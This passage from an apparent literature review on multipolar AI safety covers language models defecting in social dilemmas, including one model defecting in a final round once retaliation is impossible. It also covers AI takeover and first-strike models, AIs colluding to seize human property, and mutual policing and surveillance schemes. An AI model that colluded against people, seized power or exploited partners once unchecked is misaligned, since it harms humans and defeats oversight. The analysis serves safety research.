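These experiments showed that selfish agents can end up in mutual defection even when better outcomes are possible, and that changing their learning or rewards can prevent this. They are weak evidence about how powerful AI systems from rival developers would behave, because both the games and the agents were small. Leibo and colleagues' standard network, for example, had two hidden layers of 32 units each.

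Joint training is a bigger limitation. The agents in Gathering and Harvest adapted to one another over many rounds of the same game, and could recover from any number of disasters. Rival developers would train their systems separately, and the systems might have only one chance to avoid a catastrophe. Lerer and Peysakhovich came closer to these conditions by testing agents with unfamiliar partners, but they had trained all the agents themselves. Crandall and colleagues used much more varied partners, but mostly in games with two choices and no hidden information.

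The researchers' motives also differed. Foerster and colleagues expected learning agents to take an active part in human society, and wrote that failing to make them reciprocate "would lead to disastrous outcomes". They did much of the work at OpenAI and thanked Christiano, among others, for discussions. Their aim fits the definition of mitigation work, although their example of a future application was self-driving cars, not superintelligence. Crandall and colleagues had nearly the same aim, and hoped for further research to ensure that autonomous machines "will cooperate with humanity".

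Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted agents that could do well in everyday conflicts of interest, and did not discuss catastrophe. Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand human cooperation and to build agents that handle group tasks as people do. Both papers provide tools that could make a world of many AI systems safer, but neither is good evidence that its researchers were worried about such a world. Leibo and colleagues wanted to describe how conflict emerges, mainly as a model of human societies, so their paper is best classed as related science. These distinctions affect any estimate of spending on multi-agent safety.

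### Language models from competing developers

Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, which already have behavioral tendencies from earlier training and don't need to be trained on the game. Because the models come from competing companies, these studies provide some of the evidence that experiments with jointly trained agents could not.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from four companies in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had reported that models trained to reason step by step were less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models without such reasoning defected too.

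They then changed the rules in ways that, in theory, allow selfish players to cooperate. In the table, 0% means the payoff from universal defection and 100% the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common:

| Change to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
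| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners each round, whose past play is visible** | 32% | Not tested |
| **A mediator that players can let choose for them** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts that attach payments to actions** | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best, but both need something outside the models to carry out the agreement. Competitive pressure increased cooperation when such mechanisms were in place and reduced it otherwise. Cooperation was much weaker when partners kept changing, as they likely would in a large population of AI agents.

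Results are less bleak with other instructions and games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, mostly in games of 5 to 20 rounds. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

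A developer's newer models may cooperate much more or much less than its older ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A model with a high average can also defect at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of 10, but never in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round.

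Even agents that cooperate steadily may not be responding to their situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their remaining savings with probability p.

A fair share is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so contributing is better for the group only when p is above one half. Four of the five models contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Several could correctly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

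Groups of copies of one model could therefore look reliably cooperative without being able to adapt to anyone else. In mixed groups, one model that held back 2 units in the last round could leave the pool at 118. At a 90% risk, that mistake would cut each fair contributor's expected payoff from 20 units to 2.

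## Law, markets and mutual checks among many AI systems

In the 2026 experiments with contracts and mediators, language models cooperated because something outside them carried out the agreement. Several writers before 2019 thought that outside institutions could also keep people safe among much more powerful AI systems, even if nobody knew how to give those systems good values. Unlike Bostrom, who wanted a singleton to settle disputes, they wanted power to stay spread out, with law, trade or rival systems restraining anyone who might abuse it.

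### Hanson's case for law

Hanson made the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had overlooked law, which mattered more. A person who had to move abroad, he argued, would look for a country where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and they had little need to fear robbery or murder, rather than compare how each country's people answered a survey about values. He thought people should use similar criteria to judge immigrants and robots.

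Values would still matter a little. A hiker might prefer neighbours who stay off the trails, and someone with unusual tastes in food might prefer neighbours who share them, because more shops would then stock that food. Robots with votes could repeal the laws that protect people, and very unhappy robots might revolt. But people would have little reason to care what robots wanted if the robots got it mainly through voluntary exchange.

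Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law, because capable robots make better trading partners. Later, he argued, people will have few skills to sell and will be like someone choosing a country to retire in, living on what they own and depending on the robots to respect their property. Even a small share of a very rich economy could be enough. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept only 1% of it, they would have ten times today's total output.

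This argument works best for values that concern one's own life. If two people each care mainly about their own pleasures, it makes little difference to either what the other enjoys. But *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that people who want an AI to share their values usually mean that it should want them to flourish. In principle, such an AI would be far better for them than one that only trades with them, just as a world economy devoted to pleasing you would be better than one that merely sells you things. Hanson's proposal is therefore a way to live safely with AI systems that don't care about people, and it depends on those systems continuing to obey the law.

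### Whether powerful AIs would obey the law

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala, a researcher at MIRI, and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for making advanced AI safe and doubted that law would be enough. They warned that AI systems might have no reason to keep people around once people had negligible power. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the weaker party's wages can fall below what it needs to survive. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924, because engines had made their work worth less than their feed. An AI might also prefer to get rid of its human trading partners and replace them with better ones.

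The comparison with horses is a good argument against expecting people to live on their wages, but Hanson expected them to live on their property, which horses did not have. Sotala and Yampolskiy's other objections also apply to people who own property. A much more intelligent AI could respect people's property rights and still trick them into a series of bad trades, sell them addictive products, or gradually change their values in its own favour.

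The most direct danger is that the AIs might agree to stop protecting people's property. Hanson's answer was that the same law should keep the peace both among AIs and between AIs and people. An AI that helped to rob people would then weaken the law that protected its own property. Hanson didn't explain in detail why this would hold, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* described a possible mechanism, though its writer had at first found his claim unlikely.

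Without law, the strongest coalition can take what it likes from everyone else. Law prevents this if the members of a very large group commit themselves in advance to defending whoever is under attack. Two things then discourage them from breaking the commitment, and neither requires any kindness:

- **Punishment.** A conspiracy needs a majority of the group's power, but each new member it approaches might report it. The larger it grows, the more likely the others are to notice and punish it before it is ready.
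- **Precedent.** Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone will think another raid more likely. Many members of the first majority could be in the next minority.

The second deterrent could be strong. Suppose people own 1% of all property and many equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs took everything people own, each would become about 1% richer. But if this also gave each AI a more than 1% chance of later losing everything in the same way, its expected loss would exceed its gain. The less people own, the less AIs would gain by robbing them, so owning little would give people some protection.

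But that protection disappears if the AIs regard robbing people as a special case that sets no precedent. A clear line between humans and machines would make that view more likely, and would also help conspirators guess who would join them. The essay therefore recommends a great variety of robots and human-machine combinations, with trade and friendship across the boundary, and warns against giving humans and machines separate laws. When Hanson asked his students about robots, however, most preferred weak, low-status ones, and thought that even a person who became a robot should lose all human privileges.

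Concentrated power would also weaken the mechanism. Three AIs that together had as much power as everyone else could organise a takeover more easily than millions of people could. Human history is also an imperfect guide, because compassion may partly explain why majorities don't rob the old or the weak. The essay therefore looks at how societies treat criminals and hated minorities, who receive less compassion. It tentatively concludes that societies often treat them terribly, but usually much better than they would without law.

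### Defensive technology and mutual surveillance

A law that protects people also needs some way to detect and stop violations. The engineer Eric Drexler considered this problem in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, which here means building things with molecular precision. He worried that somebody might use self-copying molecular machines as weapons, and he proposed an "active shield", a network of defensive machines that would detect such an attack and respond automatically.

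Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2018), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, developed the idea for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded. They wanted to reduce the risks from nanotechnology and AI without a central authority. In their version, the machines in the shield would monitor one another as well as the outside world, and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. The system as a whole would have an effective monopoly on force, which it would use to prevent coercion.

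Drexler also suggested that engineers might be able to design such a defence before the machines it guards against exist, because they can simulate advanced molecular machines well before they can build them. Peterson and colleagues proposed designing the defence in the open, so that anyone could inspect it, and having many parties deploy it at the same time, so that nobody had it first. *Engines of Creation* also suggested separating experimental machines from approved products. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that special-purpose manufacturing systems could make approved products cheap and abundant, so most people would have no need to break the safety rules.

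A shield strong enough to stop an attack could itself be dangerous. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. The book itself holds that defences are feasible but will take considerable effort, and that a ban on research would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might build those defences.

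Any such defence would have to watch a great deal of activity, including work in small laboratories. Peterson and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

| Who watches | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A central authority watches everyone | Familiar | Tends to lead to abuse |
| Everyone can watch everyone, including the authorities | Can keep abuses in check | Destroys privacy |
| Automatic monitors reveal information only when agreed warning signs appear | Avoids both problems | Difficult to build |

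In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin expected surveillance to spread whatever people wanted. He therefore argued for making it reciprocal, so that citizens could watch the police and officials who watched them, and for redesigning institutions to preserve some privacy. Reciprocal transparency is more limited with AI than with officials, because people who can see everything a much more capable AI does may still not understand what it is planning. They would therefore need help from other AI systems that they had reason to trust.

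Peterson and colleagues preferred automatic monitoring and gave the example of ThinThread, a system William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, which analysts could read only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked these protections. The case shows that limited surveillance was possible, but also that an agency could easily remove the limits. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) returned to the idea with more tools, such as redaction and limits on the questions investigators may ask, and suggested using them to detect dangerous AI as well as biological terrorism.

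### Markets among programs

In papers published in 1988, Miller and Drexler had already proposed a kind of law for software, under which programs would buy and sell processing time, storage and one another's services. A program that needed to finish quickly could pay more for processing time, and one that stored a lot of data would pay rent for the space.

For such a market to work, programs must not be able to steal. Miller and Drexler relied on a security method that lets a program use only the resources it has explicitly been given access to. For example, one program might be able to send another a request but not read its memory or delete its files. Trade is then the only way to get what belongs to another program. People obey property law partly because they fear punishment, but a program in a perfectly secure system would be unable to break the rules.

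These papers were mainly about organising large software systems better, so they are not strong evidence of early concern about dangerous AI. Thirty years later, Miller and his co-authors applied the same approach to safety. Peterson and colleagues argued that knowledge of how to build advanced AI would spread quickly, and that AIs would then stay within agreed rules only if other systems enforced them. They considered good computer security essential, because an AI that could hack into the enforcers' computers could ignore the rules.

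Most of the methods needed to build secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but an industry worth trillions of dollars has built its software on insecure foundations. Peterson and colleagues doubted that even a disastrous attack would persuade companies to start again, because in a panic they would probably put more effort into familiar methods that don't work. They proposed letting secure systems grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. Even if this succeeded, it would protect only against attacks on computers, and an AI could still persuade its users to do something harmful.

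Peterson and colleagues also had a broader reason for preferring markets to a single well-designed AI. They described civilisation as already being a superintelligence made up of people and machines, with no single goal. As long as most interactions are voluntary, it tends towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. They thought strengthening this tendency would serve human values better than replacing it with programmed goals.

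They accepted, however, that human labour might become almost worthless. Hanson's retirees would need property, but many people own very little. Peterson and colleagues therefore suggested gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, which could become valuable in a fast-growing economy. These rights would help people with nothing to retire on, but would be only as secure as the law protecting them.

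### AI as a collection of services

In January 2019, just after the period covered here, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler questioned the assumption that very advanced AI would take the form of an agent with its own long-term goals. He expected companies to develop many services, each using limited time and resources to do a particular job, such as translating a document, designing an engine or creating new services. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains that AI services could thus automate AI research and eventually do almost any task, without anyone building a single superintelligent agent.

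Drexler argued that a service that designs an engine has no use for money or political power once the design is finished, and that a separate service can check its work. He also argued that people could prevent AI systems from colluding by using many systems with different knowledge and abilities and limiting communication among them.

The main difficulty is that people may prefer agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made a similar point about AI systems that only answer questions. Stock traders whose systems wait for a human to approve each decision lose to faster competitors, and armed forces have similar reasons to give weapons more autonomy. A collection of services would also become something like an agent if its owner gave one service a long-term goal and let it direct the others.

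### How the survey ranked these ideas

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed dozens of proposals and then picked out the most promising. Law and mutual policing were not among them:

| Proposal | Sotala and Yampolskiy's judgement |
|---|---|
| **Law and economic institutions** | Work only with strong enforcement by safe AIs, and only if no small group of AIs gains power too quickly |
| **AIs that police other AIs** | Can stop a single AI that goes wrong, but not a society in which most AIs are unsafe |
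| **Government regulation of AI research** | Worth supporting, despite great practical difficulties |
| **Confining an AI, restricting it to answering questions, or giving it goals that make it easier to control** | Promising in the medium term |
| **Teaching an AI human values** | The most reliable long-term approach, if it can work |

They ranked law low because they believed human police could not control very powerful AIs for long. Other AIs would have to enforce the law, and those AIs would already need to be safe. Knowing how to build safe AIs would solve most of the problem without new institutions, so they thought it better to work on safe designs first.

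This reasoning assumes that the enforcers must share human values. The defence of Hanson's proposal requires only that they own property and fear being robbed next. If that is enough, institutions could protect people from AIs that nobody had managed to make safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider this version of the argument in detail. But they were right that it requires AI to develop slowly enough for many systems to become powerful at about the same time, because an AI stronger than all the others combined would have nobody to fear.

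Proposals for mutual policing took two main forms. The researchers J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel suggested communities of AIs in which the safe ones would stop any that went wrong. Armstrong proposed a chain in which people would check an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI would check a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to a superintelligence. The chain works only if every link does, so if each of ten links had an independent 95% chance of judging the next correctly, the chain would work only about 60% of the time. A community can work even if some members fail, but it needs enough safe ones to stop them.

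### Ten per cent of many systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later defended the idea of safety in numbers in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be aligned and can defend people's interests. The philosophers think the second situation is probably safer, because even a minority of aligned AIs could protect people as part of a coalition, much as small countries gain influence through alliances.

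Whether they are right depends partly on how many allies people need. The following table assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others', and gives the chance that enough of them are aligned:

| Share of AIs that must be aligned | 1 AI | 20 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 5%** | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| **At least 25%** | 10% | 4% | 0.001% |

The law of large numbers, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite, makes the share of aligned AIs more predictable as the population grows, but no larger. With 100 AIs, the share will probably be close to 10%. A larger population is therefore much safer if people need only 5% of the AIs to be aligned, but almost certain to fail if they need 25%.

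The argument depends on the AIs failing independently. If every developer used the same training method, and that method had a 10% chance of working, then either all 100 AIs would be aligned or none would, and people would have the same 10% chance as with a single AI. The average number of aligned AIs would still be ten, but having many AIs would no longer make people any safer. If the AIs were equally likely to succeed or fail together as to fail independently, the 98% figure in the table would drop to 54%.

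AI systems are likely to share failures, partly because developers copy one another's methods. Bostrom warned in his paper on openness that systems with the same code may have the same flaw. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that AIs are easy to copy, and that AIs of similar design might coordinate better than people can. A million copies of one model would provide little more protection than one if they all had the same fault. Mutual checks would work only if developers used methods different enough that a mistake in one was unlikely to appear in the others.

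Even if every AI were misaligned, they might still keep one another in check if they wanted different things. Hanson's appeal to law is meant for this situation, and it requires a different kind of independence. The AIs' values could all have gone wrong for the same reason, as long as the AIs have no common interest in acting together against people.

Competition could also reduce the chance that each AI is aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example assumes that this chance is 10% whether there is one AI or many, but in the race models more competitors often mean fewer precautions. If competition cut the chance to 2%, the chance that 100 independent AIs included at least five aligned ones would be only 5%, which is worse than the 10% chance from a single AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy also raised the possibility that AIs with the least concern for human values might out-compete the rest. The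 share of aligned AIs could then shrink even after a good start.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also be casualties of a long war among AIs, even if many of the AIs were on their side. In the most favourable case in the table, the risk of a ruinous war would have to be about 90% for a single AI to be the safer choice. If half of the AIs' failures came from a shared cause, as in the even-chance example, a risk of about 81% would be enough.

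Rivals can provide a check only if they survive long enough to become powerful. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI to become capable enough attacks as soon as it can, and the second AI survives only if it has finished its defences. The first AI wins outright if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival 15 days behind will have its defence ready on day 25 and survive, but a rival 25 days behind won't be ready until day 35, which is too late. In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and find at least a 92% chance that only one AI will survive.

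The model assumes that the first AI always attacks and that the two cannot bargain, so it probably overstates the danger where AIs can make credible agreements. It also shows why defensive technology matters for having many systems check one another. A defence already in place when the second AI appears, as Drexler's shield was meant to be, would cut the defence time to almost nothing. But it would not save a rival whose lag was longer than the time the first AI needed to attack, unless the shield also protected rivals still under development.

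## Were the coordination proposals a route to a singleton?

Early researchers wrote about treaties, joint projects and mutual surveillance, but one could still doubt that they were preparing for a world of many powers. Perhaps the treaties were a gentler way to reach the singleton that Yudkowsky had openly favoured in 2008. If so, much of the apparent mitigation work was really an attempt to create a singleton.

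A recent online essay, *Freeing Thucydides*, explains how negotiation could have the same result as conquest. Once AI makes growth much faster, one state or company may outgrow the rest. If nobody can tell who would win, they may all prefer to have AI systems negotiate a settlement in which each gives up its military power for the best terms it can get. AI systems could also enforce the settlement in a way that was not possible for earlier treaties. Either way, a single body ends up with all the hard power, never dies and has no outside rivals.

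### Evidence in the early texts

Bostrom's definition allows this argument, because the single agency at the top can be a treaty body or a self-enforcing code. In the same 2005 paper, he treated existing international institutions as steps towards a singleton. He described a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nations to multinational organisations and regional alliances, and wrote that extending it leads to a singleton. He called the League of Nations and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, and noted that each followed a world war. Support for a singleton might likewise grow quickly after a catastrophe, or gradually as coordination problems became more pressing.

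Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, on multipolar scenarios, asks whether a singleton might form even after several superintelligent systems exist. A second leap in technology could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. The other possibility is what Bostrom calls "unification by treaty". A successful treaty could:

- prevent wars and arms races
- let everyone settle space at the best pace for all
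- slow the development of more advanced AI, so that people could vet new designs
- postpone other technologies that might threaten humanity's existence
- guarantee a standard of living, which would require some control of population
- protect digital minds from exploitation

Such a treaty would control enough to clearly fit the definition of a singleton, and it appears in a discussion of how one might form, so it is good evidence for the claim. But the plan starts from a world of many powers and is meant to make it safe by agreement, so it also meets the definition of mitigation work, and the two categories can overlap. Even in this hopeful scenario, the parties would have to make sure everyone complied.

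Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2011 that early AI systems might help with compliance. Their suggestion has three steps:

1. Some powers build AI systems that give them a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe.
2. Those powers use the systems to enforce safety rules.
3. They can then "go slow" on later steps.

If a single power held the advantage, it would become a singleton at the second step. The suggestion also requires somebody to win a dangerous race before anyone can enforce the rules against racing. Shulman and Armstrong preferred a shared agreement, and warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent, possibly as totalitarian rule.

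Shulman also considered AI inspectors for treaties. An inspector could be given unlimited access to a country's secrets but be able to report only violations, so a government might admit it even if it would refuse a human. Such inspectors could help a global regulator become a singleton without any state conquering another.

In 2018 Dafoe asked whether one or several competitors in an AI race could "stabilise" the world on their own, meaning prevent the development of world-destroying technology, without risking catastrophe. He also asked what properties people should look for in a "candidate world hegemon". He thought safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down quickly. But he raised these as questions for research, not as recommendations. He also asked which form of stabilisation would infringe least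 on others, and described security and autonomy as essential principles in tension.

### Ending the period of risk

In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dewey gave a general reason for wanting somebody to have the power to stop dangerous projects. He pointed out that if every AI project carries some risk of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until the period of risk ends.

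If each project independently has a probability r of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a risk of 2% per project, this is 82% after 10 projects, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. Halving the risk would let humanity survive about twice as many projects at the same odds. Making projects safer therefore gives humanity more time, but extinction still becomes almost certain eventually if new projects keep starting and none is completely safe.

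Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, meaning one with the authority to act in the world by itself
- a project that uses AI to gain the necessary power
- some other decisive technological advantage

The last three depend on one party becoming far stronger than the rest. Coordination doesn't, but it has to achieve the same thing, which includes dealing with developers who can't or won't put the necessary resources into safety. Dewey's list is good evidence that an early researcher saw coordination and dominance as different means to the same end.

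Perry and Uuk (2019) seem to overstate the case in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* when they write that Shulman and Dewey both advocated a global surveillance regime to detect rogue AI projects. Shulman argued that AI could make international cooperation more feasible by analysing surveillance data. Dewey did list "extreme regulation (surveillance)" as a radical option in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), the slides for a talk. But in the same slides he called planning a complete solution "probably too hard" and turned to smaller steps that would leave people in the future better informed, better coordinated and more knowledgeable about safety.

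### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a much more openly centralised proposal in a 2011 essay. He wanted to build an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the radical change that an intelligence explosion might cause. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, described an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers that could delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or prevent it forever.

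According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, the design limits the AI's power in two ways. People could prompt the AI to reinterpret its goals, and it would hand over control to another AI at a set time. However, the Nanny would also prevent any technological development that might hinder it, a power very close to the first in Bostrom's definition. The handover would end the Nanny's rule but not necessarily the singleton, since the next AI would inherit a world without rivals.

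Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, researchers at the organisation that later became MIRI, objected that making a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in making a fully benevolent superintelligence. If they were right, the proposal would not give researchers more time for the hardest work, because they would have to do that work first. Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's essay on LessWrong in *LINK*, and Vladimir Nesov replied that a Nanny seemed even harder to build safely, because it also had to carry out one specific wish. He added that people might be less receptive to warnings about a Nanny than about an ordinary AI project, presumably because a Nanny sounds like a precaution. Goertzel acknowledged the risks but thought the Nanny might be a necessary evil.

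Goertzel did not consistently favour central control, and had also suggested that communities of AIs could police one another. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, summarised the book as a case for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a small group of government-approved researchers allowed to work on it. Such a restriction would concentrate research, but would not create a singleton unless the governments also acted as one.

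### How much the definition proves

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is so broad that it might cover any global treaty that works, such as an effective ban on chemical weapons. In that case, criticizing the coordination proposals as a route to a singleton would mean little more than criticizing them as a route to effective coordination. It would not show whether early AI researchers wanted one power to rule the rest.

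Under a stricter reading of the definition, a singleton must have both supremacy over all rivals and control of matters such as taxes and territory. A treaty that limited only the training of AI models would provide neither, so most of the early proposals would not qualify.

But AI complicates the strict reading. Control of one technology usually leaves states free to compete in others, but if advanced AI brings a decisive strategic advantage, whoever controls it could control the other technologies too. An agency with a monopoly on such AI could defeat any challenger, even if its founding treaty never mentioned taxes or territory. Whether the agency was a singleton would depend on how powerful the AI was and who could give the AI orders, rather than on the treaty's wording.

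The essay *Paths to singleton* defines a singleton more narrowly, as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. This definition rules out a council of governments, but AIs could still produce a singleton by bargaining. Suppose two AIs are in conflict and the weaker one has 30% of their combined resources. The stronger AI could offer to rewrite its own goals so that it would permanently devote some share of the resources, up to 30%, to what the weaker AI wanted. If the weaker AI accepted, they would avoid a fight and only one agent would remain.

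This is a literal case of reaching a singleton by gentler means. It also resembles Critch's proposal for one AI that serves two owners, although his aim was to prevent a race. According to the essay, the distinction matters for safety because if one agent will control everything, making its values compatible with human survival is essential and may be the only problem that needs solving. Building institutions that give agents a lasting reason to cooperate may matter more if many of them will remain.

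### Proposals with nobody in charge

Much of the early policy work needed no supreme authority. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed professional guidelines, technical standards and a consortium of AI companies among the efforts already under way to influence AI. These arrangements depend mostly on persuasion and voluntary participation.

The risk researcher Seth Baum argued that outside regulation could backfire by making AI researchers look for ways around it. He put more trust in measures that would make them want to build safe systems. Researchers could form groups and hold conferences that openly promoted safety. They could also work with "allies" that want reliable AI and can fund it, such as car manufacturers and the armed forces. Baum also suggested having researchers state publicly that they care about safety and reminding them when they act otherwise,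 because the discomfort of inconsistency might lead them to take safety more seriously. These measures are hard to describe as a plan for world government, though they also would not stop a determined developer.

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith's 2018 proposal has been described in very different ways. Everitt and his co-authors reported it as a call for a global regulatory body. Perry and Uuk described it as a soft-law regime, meaning one without binding rules, which would host discussions and help set international standards. A body of that kind has no means to coerce anyone, even if it is called a global regulatory body.

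Grant Wilson's 2013 treaty proposal went further. A panel of experts would decide whether AI or another technology had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and member states would then have to regulate the research or temporarily ban it. The experts would have authority over that one decision, but the states would carry it out. Programs such as FairBot need even less central authority, because each protects itself by refusing to cooperate with programs that would exploit it.

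Many discussions turned to central authority, perhaps partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. A reader of *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a recent LessWrong post, cited the researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that a single power may seem natural partly for this reason. The reader recalled that in 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted a global war, a world government or a collapse of population by 2000, none of which happened. The example shows that rival powers can avoid catastrophe for decades without merging, though it doesn't show that they could do so with much more dangerous technology. Another participant thought the long-term trend of history still led towards a single power.

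### A test for individual proposals

Four questions distinguish the proposals better than the definition does:

- **Is there a final authority?** This means a body that can overrule every member on the matters that determine who holds power.
- **Can members leave?** A member that can withdraw and keep its own capabilities remains an independent power.
- **Who controls enforcement?** Power stays spread out if members punish violations themselves, but not if one body has enough force to coerce them all.
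- **Does one party end up dominant?** It may do so even under rules that treat everyone equally.

A proposal is clearly a route to a singleton if it has a final authority that members cannot escape, with one controller that dominates the rest. The opposite answers put it clearly on the other side. The table applies the test to nine proposals:

| Proposal | Final authority? | Can members leave? | Who controls enforcement? | One dominant party? | Result |
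|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asilomar principle on racing** | No | Yes | Nobody | No | Not a singleton |
| **Programs that read each other's code** | No | Yes, by submitting other programs | Each program | No | Not a singleton |
| **Inspections backed by states' sanctions** | Only on compliance | Probably | Member states | No | Not a singleton |
| **OpenAI's promise to help a leading rival** | No | Yes | OpenAI | Possibly the leading project | Unclear |
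| **One AI with two national owners** | The agreed policy | Not if the contract holds | Not specified | Possibly the AI or one owner | Unclear |
| **Active shield of defensive machines** | The shield's rules | No | Many parties' machines | No | Unclear |
| **Global authority with a monopoly on strategic AI** | Yes | Only by giving up access to such AI | The authority | The authority | Singleton, if AI is decisive |
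| **One leading power enforcing rules with early AI** | The leading power | No | The leading power | Yes | Singleton |
| **AI Nanny** | The AI | No | The AI | The AI | Singleton |

A standards agency would get the same result as the Asilomar principle. Of the four kinds of institution that Dafoe described, only the two strongest come close to a singleton. So the claim that the coordination proposals were a route to a singleton fits a few of them well but is false of the literature as a whole. It fits the technical research least, since programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, agents with surrogate goals and agents that learn to reciprocate are all ways for separate parties to get along.

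### The unclear cases

OpenAI's promise creates no authority, but keeping it would leave the leading project with one fewer competitor. Merging teams, as recommended on the basis of the 2013 race model, would have a similar effect. If being first to build advanced AI decides the whole outcome, merging all the leading teams would make the race safer and also produce a single winner. If AI brings a smaller advantage, the merged project would be a large company or alliance that still had rivals.

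The AI with two owners could also become a singleton or not, depending on who owned it and how powerful it was. Two medium-sized countries that shared one system among many would be running a joint venture. If the owners were the United States and China, and the system was stronger than all others combined, their peaceful agreement would create a singleton for everyone else. People in other countries would have no more say than if one of the two had won a race. Critch's rule would protect the two owners' expectations at the start but give nothing to countries outside the contract.

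Peterson and her co-authors proposed the active shield as an alternative to central authority, but it would have an effective monopoly on force and nobody could opt out, so it resembles Bostrom's self-enforcing code. Hanson's proposal for law among AIs raises the same difficulty. If these are singletons, they have no ruler, so no tyrant could inherit the top position, but everyone could still be stuck with bad rules.

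In each case, the answer depends on facts the proposals leave open, such as how large an advantage AI brings and how many rivals remain outside the agreement.

### Sharing control of enforcement

The need for enforcement is the most likely reason a modest treaty would move towards a singleton. A state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish, so the other members would have to stop it beforehand. That would require close surveillance and a quick decision to intervene, both of which are easier for a single authority.

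That authority could still belong to several powers. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a recent proposal, combines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the 2025 scheme for deterrence by sabotage, with earlier ideas for centralised international control. It is partly meant to keep power from concentrating in unelected hands.

A simple calculation shows what sharing control could achieve. Suppose each of five powers has a 90% chance of supporting intervention against a project that really is dangerous, and a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of the system, such as an attack on a harmless competitor. If they decide independently, the results depend on how many must agree:

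| Who must agree | Intervenes against a real danger | Abuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| **One power alone** | 90% | 10% |
| **All five** | 59% | 0.001% |
| **Any three of the five** | 99% | 0.9% |

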